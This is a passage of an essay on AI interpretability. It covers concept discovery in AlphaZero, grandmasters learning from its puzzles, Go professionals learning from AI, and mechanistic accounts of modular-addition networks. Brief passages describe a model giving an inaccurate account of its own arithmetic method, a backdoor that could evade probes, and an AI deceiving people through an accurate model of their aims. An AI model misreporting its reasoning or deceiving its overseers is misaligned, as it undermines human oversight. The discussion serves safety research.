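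Other moves have no such explanation. With seven pieces on the board, some wins take more than 500 moves against the best defence, and even grandmasters can't say what most of these moves accomplish. They might point out that a move restricts the enemy king, but another move that restricts it just as much may throw away the win. The only reason anyone can give for the winning move is that checking every reply shows it wins. Perhaps nobody has found the right concept yet, but if none exists, the last part of Olah's curve could be worse than he expected, because perfect play would not follow clear concepts, even alien ones.

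However, a network of limited size can't store such a database. AlphaZero's 20 blocks contain 40 convolutional layers, each with about 3 × 3 × 256 × 256 weights, for a total of roughly 24 million. There are more than 400 trillion legal positions with up to seven pieces, and recording a win, draw or loss for each takes log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, without compression. If every weight holds 32 bits, the whole network could store the results of about one in 900,000 of these positions. It also couldn't memorise its training data, since it trained on more than 100 examples for every weight.

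Most of what the network has learned about endgames must therefore be patterns that apply to many positions. When a position fits none of them, the network will probably evaluate it wrongly, but the tree search may still find the right move. If it does, the lines it examined explain the move, and a person can at least read through them.

Limited size forces a network to compress what it learns into patterns, so it can't play entirely by unexplained facts. Those patterns may still be alien to people, because what a convolutional network can compute with few weights may be very hard to put into words.

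A larger network could use its extra parameters to memorise positions one by one, which would make it more like a database, although Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to prefer simpler solutions. Researchers could test this by training networks of different sizes on part of a database of solved endgames and seeing which additional positions the larger ones get right. If these include many positions that were not in the training data and that share some feature, the larger networks have probably learned new patterns. If the improvement is mostly limited to positions they trained on, the extra parameters have mainly helped them memorise.

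## Can people learn what the network knows and they do not?

Most of the patterns in AlphaZero's later layers have no name in chess, and endgame databases contain moves that no one can explain. But an unfamiliar concept may still be learnable, as forks and pins are for beginners. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that people lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), adds the number of puzzles each player solved.

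### What only the machine knows

The team used *M* for what the machine knows and *H* for what people know. Material and king safety belong to both sets. If the machine is KataGo, a reliable rule for when an encircled group is safe belongs only to *H*. The team was interested in *M* − *H*, what only the machine knows. Its example was the 37th move of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised Lee and the commentators.

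Superhuman play alone doesn't prove that *M* − *H* contains any concepts, since a program could win with familiar ones by calculating further ahead. Schut and colleagues also count new ways of combining familiar concepts as superhuman knowledge, so the knowledge they were looking for need not be very strange.

To check whether there was anything to find, the team ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. This gives two tables of activations for each layer, one for each set of games, with a row for each position and a column for each activation. The rank of a table is the number of independent directions in which its rows vary. If the third activation always equals the sum of the first two, those three columns have a rank of at most two.

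In layer 19, the last before the network splits into policy and value, the rank was 7,857 for the human games and 8,269 for AlphaZero's, about 5% higher. In the raw input, the human games had the slightly higher rank (730 against 728), so the difference doesn't come from AlphaZero's boards being more varied. The team takes this as a hint that AlphaZero's games contain concepts that human games lack. But AlphaZero trained on its own games, so its network may just record more detail in positions of that kind.

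### A direction that separates two plans

The probes in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* needed a list of known concepts, so they could only find what people and the machine share. Schut and colleagues instead started from AlphaZero's own choices. When its tree search prefers one line of play to another, some concept may explain the preference. The team looked for a direction in the activations that separates the two lines:

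minimise ‖**v**‖₁ such that **v**·**z**ₜ⁺ ≥ **v**·**z**ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

Here **z**ₜ⁺ is the list of activations after *t* moves of the chosen line, **z**ₜ⁻ is the same for a clearly worse line, and **v** is the candidate concept. Suppose there were only three activations, with values (2, 5, 1) in the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) in the worse one. The direction **v** = (0, 1, 0) gives the chosen line 5 and the worse line 3, so it meets the condition. Minimising ‖**v**‖₁ keeps the number of activations small, as it did for the earlier probes. A **v** of all zeros would also meet the condition, so the program presumably requires some minimum difference. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

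The team also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off later, to make accidental differences less likely. But one search still yields only a few dozen conditions, and the layer has 16,384 activations, so some direction will nearly always satisfy the conditions, whether or not it corresponds to anything a player could use.

The method works on concepts that people already have. Using labelled positions for strategic themes, it found directions that passed about 92% of the comparisons on new positions. For Stockfish's concepts, the figure was 76%. When the team pushed the network's activations along the direction for a theme, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. The earlier probing study lacked this causal evidence, although the evidence covers familiar themes and not the new concepts.

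### Choosing what to teach

Most of the candidate concepts were useless for teaching, so the team filtered them. It started with positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, chose different moves, because anything that separates two such strong players is unlikely to be elementary.

Next, the team tested whether another network could learn each concept. It collected more positions, called prototypes, in which the same direction **v** separated AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. To get a student network that didn't already know the concept, the team used the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that agreed with the finished network's move in fewer than 20% of these positions. This requirement eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. The team then trained the student to match the finished network's policy on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest.

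For comparison, the team trained the same checkpoint on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It learned much less than the pupil trained on the prototypes. But that pupil also did better on random positions. The prototypes may therefore have been good training material in general, so the pupil's progress is only partial evidence that it learned one particular concept.

The last filter was for novelty. The team tried to rebuild **v** from the main directions of variation in the activations from human games, and then from those in the activations from AlphaZero's games. It kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. A concept that passes is poorly represented in AlphaZero's encoding of the sampled grandmaster games, but some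 grandmasters may still know it.

### Four grandmasters

The pupils in the main experiment were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles unaided. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and the main lines from its search. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

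The results are anonymous, so the numbers below don't follow the order of the names:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The journal version gives the last change as 6 points, which would fit 7 of 16.) Together, the four solved 25% of the puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's answers and 47% after. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

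The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight gains and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the overall result.

It is much harder to say what the grandmasters learned, because the study had no control group. All of them saw AlphaZero's answers to puzzles about the same concepts they were later tested on. They may have learned only that the answer in this experiment tends to be a quiet, odd-looking move. The team acknowledges this possibility but argues that it is less likely with top players, because they routinely look for moves that aren't obvious.

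The team did not use a control for the grandmasters, though one would have been easy to design because the team had already used one for the networks. Some grandmasters could have studied AlphaZero's answers to puzzles from other concepts before taking the same final test. If they had improved just as much, the concepts would not have been the cause. The team chose to try more concepts instead because so few players are this strong and they had so little time to give.

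The scoring may also have missed some learning, because in the final phase the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then chose another.

### A bishop that takes the long way round

The team describes one concept as improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's and exploiting tactical weaknesses. In the first puzzle, White has to develop a bishop. The grandmaster put it on e3, a natural square. AlphaZero puts it on g5, where Black can chase it by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then goes to e3 after all, so White seems to have given Black a free move.

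But the pawn on h6 is a weakness. In one line, White captures a central pawn with the queen and lets Black win the queen for a knight, a bishop and a pawn. On the conventional scale, White gives up nine points and gets seven. White still stands better because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king vulnerable, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

After studying the lines, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever" and explained that the pawn on h6 "serves as a hook for the pawn advance g4-g5", meaning that White's pawns have something to attack when they advance towards the king. A club player can follow this reason. Provoking a pawn move in this way is a known idea, but its connection with a long-term queen sacrifice may be new.

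The second puzzle for this concept looks quite different. White's king stands on b1, and AlphaZero makes a modest queen move to prepare to push the pawn in front of the king. The grandmaster had wanted to advance on the other side of the board and called the push "not natural".

The grandmaster failed all four of the first puzzles for this concept, then solved two of the four new ones. Both solutions were bishop moves. One drives a rook to a passive square before White turns to the other side of the board, and the other prevents a pawn advance while giving Black's pieces more scope. Schut and colleagues conclude that the grandmaster may have learned the concept.

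This single success is weak evidence. A player who learns nothing and has a 25% chance of solving each puzzle has about an 8% chance of solving none of the first four and at least two of the next four. Among 13 concepts, we should therefore expect roughly one such improvement by luck.

It is also unclear what the puzzles have in common, as the team admits, and its description could apply to many good moves. The team compared the new concept's direction with those of known concepts and found links to space and to recapturing pieces, but these links don't tell a player when to use the concept.

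### Right moves, wrong reasons

One grandmaster tried and failed to learn another concept, which involves playing for space while behind in material. In an early puzzle, White is a pawn down, and the grandmaster correctly chose to advance a pawn near White's king. AlphaZero's lines then showed a follow-up the grandmaster had missed, in which the queen moves behind the pawns and White advances them without hurry.

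In a later puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero pushes the a-pawn instead of trying to win back material. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could use a rook to hold on to the extra material. AlphaZero lets Black do this because the rook is badly placed there, and it keeps pushing the pawn to damage Black's pawn structure. The grandmaster had found the right move in the first puzzle without fully sharing AlphaZero's reasons for it, and the second puzzle required those reasons.

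Some of AlphaZero's other moves may not be worth learning. In one drawn endgame, AlphaZero forces the draw at once. A grandmaster objected that Black could keep playing without risk and hope for a mistake, and called AlphaZero's choice "Practically definitely a wrong move." AlphaZero learned by playing an opponent as strong as itself, so its training did not reward setting traps for a weaker one. In another puzzle, its search finds a tactical defence, so it keeps the queens on the board in a position that looks dangerous. A person who copied that decision without being able to calculate the defence could easily lose.

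### What Go players learned

Professional Go offers far more data on whether people can learn from a superhuman program, though no experimenter controls what the players study. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move as 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it lost compared with KataGo's preferred move, so a move that lowers the chance from 55% to 52% scores 97.

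The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of superhuman programs in 2017. Players also began to depart sooner from sequences used in earlier games. Before 2016, the move that first made a game unique was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, these novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which nearly closed the gap.

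The players might simply have memorised the programs' moves, so the researchers tested this in several ways:

- About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too.
- By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that was new to the records, yet moves 21 to 50 also improved.
- Players improved at answering an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line.
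- Adding 600,000 moves from games between programs to the historical record hardly changed the rise in novelty.

These results rule out the possibility that players are only memorising whole openings, but not that they are copying on a smaller scale. The full board may be new by move 21 while one corner still contains a pattern that a player has studied with a program. A move that isn't KataGo's first choice may also be its second, or another program's first. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, also found that professionals improved most in the early part of the game, and that their moves came closer to the program's suggestions. Imitation evidently explains part of the improvement. Professionals now train by reproducing the programs' moves as closely as they can, according to AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional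 Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, a summary of magazine reporting from Seoul.

An earlier study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), tried to separate the effect of seeing an AI's moves from that of seeing the reasons for them, using 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals. From March 2016, the players could study AlphaGo's games but had to guess the reasons for its moves. Leela Zero, an open-source program released in October 2017, also showed them its candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each, and the likely continuation. The professionals improved only slightly in the first period and markedly in the second, with almost all of the improvement in the first 50 moves of their games.

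Some South Korean players had no access to the programs during their compulsory military service, so they formed a comparison group. Players with access improved after Leela Zero's release, while those without it did not. This makes it more likely that the programs caused the improvement, although soldiers presumably also had less time to practise.

The study concludes that professionals learned from the program's reasoning, but Karlsson, an essayist who discusses the study, isn't convinced. Leela Zero made its analysis available, but it also let players analyze any position they liked, as often as they liked, so they could collect far more good moves than AlphaGo's published games contained. Leela Zero's analysis also consists of numbers and further moves. A line of play can show that a move works, but the player still has to figure out which feature of the position made it work. The grandmasters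 in the AlphaZero study had the same task, since they too saw only lines.

Someone who has learned only a move will also play it in similar positions where it is wrong, while someone who knows the reason for it will notice when that reason no longer applies. In the bishop puzzle, a good test would be to change the position so that a pawn on h6 does no harm, and see whether the player still provokes it.

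### Explanations that have to work on new boards

In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (October 2026), Press and Golubev apply a test of this kind to written explanations. They ask why Stockfish prefers one move to another, and the answer must be a motif, a short program that returns true or false for any position. For example, a motif might check whether the player to move is ahead in material.

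For each of 100 positions from master games, the researchers used Stockfish to continue play after the best move and after a weaker one. They gave a language model four boards that followed the best move and four that followed the weaker one, and had it propose motifs that hold only for the first group. They then tested each motif on eight new boards of each kind and on eight "nearby negatives", where play began with the best move but the player later threw away the advantage. These look much like the other boards that followed the best move. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the three groups.

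The motif "Black has a pawn on d6" shows why the third group is needed. In one example, it correctly separates the boards after the two moves. But it also holds for the nearby negative, where the advantage is gone, so it describes the boards without explaining who is better.

Language models did poorly when asked directly. The best of eight models scored 17.3%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 6.2% and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 3.1%. Many of the models' motifs depended on incidental details, such as a queen on a particular square.

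Press and Golubev's method, BinProp, has the model build a general collection of motifs before explaining any particular move. The model proposes one motif at a time, and BinProp tests it on 100,000 winning and 100,000 losing positions. For example, the player is ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones, a difference of 56 percentage points. BinProp keeps a motif if the difference exceeds one point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate a better one. After 100 rounds, it explains a move by choosing motifs that have a large general difference and also fit the boards at hand well. All eight models improved, to scores between 17.4% and 29.6%, and Fable 5 now scored highest. The method also raised every model's score in Go.

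The scale of these scores is misleading. A rule that amounted to a coin toss for each board would average 2.8 out of eight correct in its worst group, or 35%, which is higher than any of the models' scores. A real chess feature often holds for nearly all the boards from one starting position or for hardly any, so when it fails, it tends to score close to zero. Some of BinProp's gain could therefore come from motifs that vary more from board to board, rather than from better explanations. Most of Fable 5's motifs combine several ideas and can be true for different reasons in different positions.

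Two other checks suggest that the gain is at least partly real. Simple evaluators built from higher-scoring motifs more often matched Stockfish's choice of the better of two continuations. Fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations without knowing which method had produced them, and preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 judgements. But the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time.

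Even a motif that generalised perfectly would not have to match how Stockfish chose its move. Press and Golubev say that their score measures whether an idea generalises, not whether it matches the engine's internal computation. BinProp uses the boards to derive a rule that anyone can read, without looking inside the engine. Schut and colleagues work from AlphaZero's activations, but they struggle to describe the direction they get. A readable rule may be enough for a player who wants to improve, but not for someone who needs to know why the system chose its move.

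### Words for machine concepts

BinProp's language models learned chess from human writing, and many of their motifs are standard ideas, such as having two bishops against one. A few are less familiar, including one that is true when the share of legal moves that risk losing the moved piece is at least 12 percentage points higher for the opponent. Players know the feeling of having no safe moves but have no word for this exact comparison.

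Schut and colleagues suspect that a truly new concept may need a new term, because any description in existing words will make it sound like something familiar. They avoided the problem by teaching with puzzles. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words instead. They assume that people and machines have different concepts, and treat interpretability as a problem of communication between them. They argue that a useful new word should be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to convey precise information.

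As a demonstration, they taught a language model one new word that controls the length of its answers and another that makes its answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so both words teach the machine a human concept. These examples don't attempt the harder task of teaching people a word for a concept that only the machine has.

A new word is helpful only if people can learn when to use it. Chess players can define "the opposition" by the placement of two kings, show it on a diagram and check whether a student recognises it elsewhere. Researchers could name the concept behind the bishop move today, but they would have only AlphaZero's activations to define it. That might be enough for a first test. They could teach the name with examples, then ask players to sort new positions by whether the concept applies, including some similar-looking pairs where it applies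 to only one. If the players' answers matched the direction in the activations, they would have learned the concept even if nobody could yet put it into other words.

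## Must a system think like a person to be understood?

The argument from chess to understandable AI assumes that a network has to think somewhat like a person before people can understand it. One of the best-understood neural networks is a counterexample. It does a simple kind of arithmetic by a method hardly anyone would use, and researchers worked out most of that method from the network's weights and activations.

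### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer with one layer to do modular addition. It added pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, with totals starting again from zero at 113, as hours do on a clock, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. At first it only memorised these. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get the other sums right too, so it must have found a general method. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

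The method treats every number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. They add up to 450°, which is a full turn plus 90°, or 3 o'clock. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds lengths along a line. On a line, the total would continue past 12 instead of returning to the start.

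Inside the network, a number *a* is represented by the cosine and sine of its angle θ<sub>*a*</sub>. The network adds two angles with a formula from school trigonometry (and a similar one for the sine):

cos(θ<sub>*a*</sub> + θ<sub>*b*</sub>) = cos θ<sub>*a*</sub> cos θ<sub>*b*</sub> − sin θ<sub>*a*</sub> sin θ<sub>*b*</sub>

It then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(θ<sub>*a*</sub> + θ<sub>*b*</sub> − θ<sub>*c*</sub>), which is highest when *c* is correct. For 7 + 8, the answer 3 scores cos 0°, or 1. Its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

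With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours are only about 3° apart, so a wrong answer could score 0.998. The network separates them better by using several circles, on which the numbers advance at different speeds. Suppose a second clock moves 150° per hour. The sum 7 + 8 still ends up at 90°, and so does 3, but 4 is now at 240° and scores −0.87. Adding the scores from both clocks gives 3 a total of 2 and every other answer at most 1. The network mainly used five speeds, or "frequencies". If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number up about −2.

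### How the team checked it

Nanda and colleagues noticed that the network's weights and activations rise and fall at regular intervals as the input numbers increase. They then found that the weights converting the middle layer's activations into answers depend almost entirely on ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies.

More convincingly, they replaced parts of the network with their formulas. Of the 512 neurons in the middle layer, 433 closely followed a formula with a single frequency, and replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Keeping only the part of the activations that lies along the ten directions halved the loss. Removing that part and keeping the rest raised the loss from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

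These tests show much more than the chess probes do, because a formula can replace part of a network only if it describes what that part contributes.

The analysis also revealed progress that someone testing only the network's answers would have missed. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, the network's performance on unseen sums stayed poor, but the part of its output that used the five frequencies was already improving. However, the team knew which frequencies to look for because they had studied the finished network, and they say they can't predict when such a jump in performance will happen.

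### Clocks, pizzas and votes

Other networks seem to do the same task differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the method above the "Clock" and describes another, the "Pizza", found in networks whose design makes it harder to multiply one input by the other. The Pizza method averages the two points. The midpoint between 7 and 8 lies inside the circle in the direction of 225°, and doubling that angle gives 450°, which is 3 o'clock again.

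This fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The Pizza score therefore has an extra factor:

|cos((θ<sub>*a*</sub> − θ<sub>*b*</sub>)/2)| × cos(θ<sub>*a*</sub> + θ<sub>*b*</sub> − θ<sub>*c*</sub>)

The factor is 0.97 for 7 and 8, but 0 for 1 and 7. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one may not be opposite on another. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave the right answer to 32.8% of sums, and three circles together gave the right answer to 91.4%.

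Zhong and colleagues reported that small changes to a network's design could switch it from one method to the other, and that some networks ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel. If so, researchers who understand one network may have to start again with the next, even when both have learned the same task.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these are versions of one general method. Each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer fits all the groups. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The networks do this approximately, so some candidates fit better than others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*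 (2026) describes the process as a majority vote, in which each neuron is biased but the combined votes give the correct answer.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) challenge the Clock most directly, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined hundreds of circuits, including the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as a Clock. They found the same flat disc of averaged points in its middle layer as in a Pizza network, and they conclude that the Clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". If they are right, the original account was wrong about how the network combines its two inputs. The rival accounts also use the circles and frequencies, so those are not in dispute.

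The Pizza account was also incomplete. Zhong and colleagues listed one layer's output for every possible input, which confirmed that the layer doubles the angle but, as *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out, didn't explain how. The later study explains the layer's computation as a form of numerical integration, which approximates an area by adding up thin slices.

Researchers have spent years studying a network with a few hundred neurons and still disagree about one of its steps, which shows how much work a complete account can take. But the difficulty did not come from the network adding differently from people.

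### Whose concepts?

One objection to using this network as a counterexample is that the researchers may have succeeded only because it happened to use concepts people already had, such as rotations and cosines.

Modular multiplication supports part of this objection. Networks can learn it too, but earlier studies found that they used all the frequencies rather than a few, which suggested a less interpretable method. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), this result came from breaking the weights down into frequencies in a way that suits addition. When the new study used the equivalent technique for multiplication, a few frequencies stood out, revealing that the network turns multiplication into addition, much as people once did with tables of logarithms.

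Multiplication with remainders after division by 7 shows how this works. The first six powers of 3 leave remainders of 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their positions in this list. Since 2 is second and 6 is third, the answer is the fifth remainder, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 divided by 7 leaves 5.

Understanding a network therefore requires concepts that fit it, and researchers may have to search for them. These concepts can come from any part of human knowledge, or be new, as some of AlphaZero's may be. They don't have to be the ones people use for the same task. For example, cosines can explain how a network does clock arithmetic, though few people think of cosines when they work out when a three-hour meeting will end.

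### Human-like and still hard to understand

Two people normally share far more concepts than a person and a chess network do, yet people often can't correctly explain their own actions. The players in Bilalić's experiment who said they were looking for a better mate gave an explanation any chess player would understand, but their eye movements contradicted it.

A language model can also give a familiar explanation that doesn't match its computation. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a study of how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds numbers. The model estimates the size of the answer and works out its last digit in parallel. For 36 + 59, it might estimate that the answer is in the nineties while working out that it ends in 5, which leaves only 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

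The model's explanation described a correct, human-like way of adding, but not the one the network had used. This is probably because the model learned to explain sums from texts in which people describe the school method, while its own method developed because it gave right answers. Nothing in that process would make the explanation match the method the network uses.

The model may resemble people both in the shortcut it uses to add and in its poor account of that shortcut. A person might also guess that 36 + 59 is in the nineties, check the last digit and then, if asked, recite the method they learned at school. But this resemblance doesn't help someone who needs to know how the model got its answer.

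### Understanding for what purpose?

"Understanding" a network can mean several things, and the chess evidence supports some of them much better than others.

| Goal | What success would require | What the chess and Go evidence offers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise some of the network's concepts | Finding familiar information in its activations | Good evidence for many concepts |
| Predict ordinary behaviour | Saying in advance what it will do in typical cases | Limited success |
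| Give a complete and faithful account | Describing the computation well enough to replace it | Parts of a few mechanisms |
| Rule out rare harmful behaviour | Showing that no possible input leads to it | Almost nothing, and one clear warning |

Progress on one of these goals doesn't guarantee progress on the others. A second copy of AlphaZero would predict the first one's moves very well without explaining any of them. A researcher can find king safety in the activations and still be unable to predict a move. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's lines got better at choosing its moves, but still missed more than half of them in the final test. Those puzzles were chosen to be difficult, so the grandmasters would presumably have done better in typical positions. But much of that success would come from their own skill, since strong players often find the same good move.

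The best evidence for a faithful account comes from the experiments on Leela's look-ahead, which explain part of how Leela chooses some moves in hard puzzles. Nanda and colleagues replaced most of their network's middle layer with formulas and showed that the network still performed equally well, but nobody has done this for most of a strong chess network.

Ruling out a behaviour is sometimes easy. AlphaZero never plays an illegal move, because the program blocks them whatever the network computes. The small arithmetic network is easy to check because anyone can run all 12,769 sums and see whether it gets one wrong.

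Neither approach is enough to rule out a behaviour that nobody can define in a line of code when the system has too many possible inputs to test. Researchers would need a general argument about how the network works that covers every part that could produce the behaviour. An account of 95% of the network might leave out the part that produces it.

### What an average leaves out

The scores in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* are averages, so they are poorly suited to ruling out rare failures. An *r*² of 0.75 leaves a quarter of the variation in a concept unexplained, but there can be a serious error even when the score is very close to 1.

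Suppose a probe for Stockfish's total score is exactly right in 9,999 positions out of 10,000, and in the remaining one it is wrong by nine pawns, the value of a queen. If the true scores have a standard deviation of two pawns, then

*r*² = 1 − (9² / 10,000) / 2² ≈ 0.998

A game in which each side makes 40 moves has about 80 positions, so an error as large as the value of a queen would occur about once in every 125 games.

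The unexplained part can also be harmless, as it probably was in the queen exchanges that McGrath and colleagues examined. Its size is therefore a poor guide to the danger, and researchers have to look at which positions are left unexplained. Even a perfect score would cover only the concepts they tested.

Another problem is that the probes' scores only measure how well they work in positions from human games. KataGo's blind spot rarely mattered in ordinary games, but it made KataGo lose to an opponent trained to exploit it. A failure's rarity in normal play offers no protection when someone is choosing the inputs to cause it.

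Someone could deliberately create the same situation by planting a backdoor in the network, which is a hidden response to a particular trigger. If the trigger never occurred in the test games, every probe could score exactly as before.

This limits what others can conclude from the chess studies, because the probes could pass every test in the paper even if the network had a disastrous weakness. It is not a criticism of the studies, which were not meant to find rare failures.

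### A cheaper place to start

McGrath and colleagues claimed that finding human concepts in AlphaZero makes closer study of the network worthwhile. That is more modest than claiming AI would be easier to understand because networks learn chess the way people do. Shared concepts make it easier to start studying the network, because researchers already know some of what to look for and can write tests for it.

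The arithmetic networks show how useful it can be to know in advance which concepts to look for. Researchers had to discover from the weights that the networks used circles, and for multiplication they first used the wrong mathematics to analyze them. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on the one task they studied. In a network with millions of weights, a list of likely concepts could save years of searching. For example, the familiar concepts of threats and king safety helped researchers find one reason why Leela rejects some winning sacrifices.

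Familiar concepts can also mislead. Addition on a clock face is an appealing explanation because it is easy to picture. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, it is wrong about a central step even in the network that served as the standard example. Researchers who label a group of activations "king safety" could similarly stop investigating too soon, because they know what the words mean and assume they know what the activations do. They should still test the explanation by changing or replacing that part of the network.

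This more modest claim seems right to the extent that researchers treat shared concepts as hypotheses. Such concepts make human-like networks easier to start studying, but they don't guarantee a faithful account, let alone one complete enough to rule out harm.

### Understanding and shared aims

Even a complete understanding of a system would not make it safe. A chess player may understand the opponent's plan and still be checkmated. A system could also share people's concepts without sharing their aims. AlphaZero's information about king safety is as useful for attacking a king as for defending one, and an advanced AI system could likewise deceive people by using an accurate idea of what they want.

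Understanding would still help, because people who can see that a system has a harmful aim have a chance to retrain it or refuse to use it. They must first find and recognise the aim inside the network, before it shows in the system's behaviour. The chess studies don't test whether people can do this. AlphaZero's designers chose to reward it for the result of the game, so nobody has had to search its activations to discover its aim.

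## Does the chess evidence carry over to general-purpose AI?

AlphaZero learned one game from its results alone. Most of the worry about understanding AI concerns large language models such as Claude and ChatGPT, which learn differently. They first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, a stage called pre-training. In later stages, called post-training, developers train them to follow instructions and, for many recent models, to solve problems by trial and error.

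### What changes outside chess

Chess has fixed rules, and players have been naming its concepts for centuries. Stockfish's programmers had already turned many of those concepts into formulas. Nobody has a formula for deception or fairness, and people disagree about what counts as either. This makes it harder to test a language model for human concepts, though the model may well contain them.

Language models, however, have to predict text as varied as recipes, court judgments and quarrels between characters in a novel. Rohin Shah expected this kind of variety to favour the features that people already use.

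Chess also has a goal that anyone can check. Predicting text is an equally exact goal, but developers want something vaguer, such as helpfulness, and they train for it with human ratings and automatic tests as substitutes. A language model may therefore end up with aims that nobody chose. This is a reason to understand language models better than anyone has needed to understand AlphaZero.

The most important difference is that general-purpose models are trained on human text. This makes them likely to learn human concepts, because a representation of jealousy helps predict what a jealous character will say next. It also makes those concepts weaker evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the model may have copied them, as AlphaGo could have copied habits from human games. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to understand the model, because a copied concept is as easy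 to recognise as one the network found by itself.

### "Not alien at all"

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience on LessWrong, gives the most weight to training on human text. He holds that language models learn very much like the cortex, arrive at the same internal representations and are "not alien at all". He argues that training one network on another's output copies the original, so training on human text copies the human brain. He doesn't conclude that such models are safe, because people think alike and still have conflicting aims.

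Cannell had made a more general argument years earlier, in comments on Kaj Sotala's essay *Concept Safety* (2015). He wrote that as learners get closer to the best possible solution for their data and computing power, fewer different solutions remain, so good learners should end up alike. His evidence was that vision networks learn filters in their first layer that respond to edges, similar to those the first stage of the visual cortex uses to break down an image.

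Sotala answered that this needs two further assumptions: that the same way of organising information is best for both brain cells and digital computers, and that evolution has brought the brain close to it. He found the second assumption plausible for old skills such as combining sight and touch, but not for recent ones such as abstract mathematics. If he is right, advanced AI is least likely to have human-like concepts in some of the fields where people most want its help.

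Edge detectors are also much simpler than concepts such as deception, and the most accurate networks became less similar to the monkey brain in later parts of the visual system. A network can also copy a system's output without copying how the system works. The chess network that Lomasov and colleagues studied learned from Stockfish's evaluations, which depend on search, but it plays without search. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Haiku describes the school method of addition but adds in a different way. Training on human text is good evidence that a model shares people's concepts, but much weaker evidence that it works the way people do.

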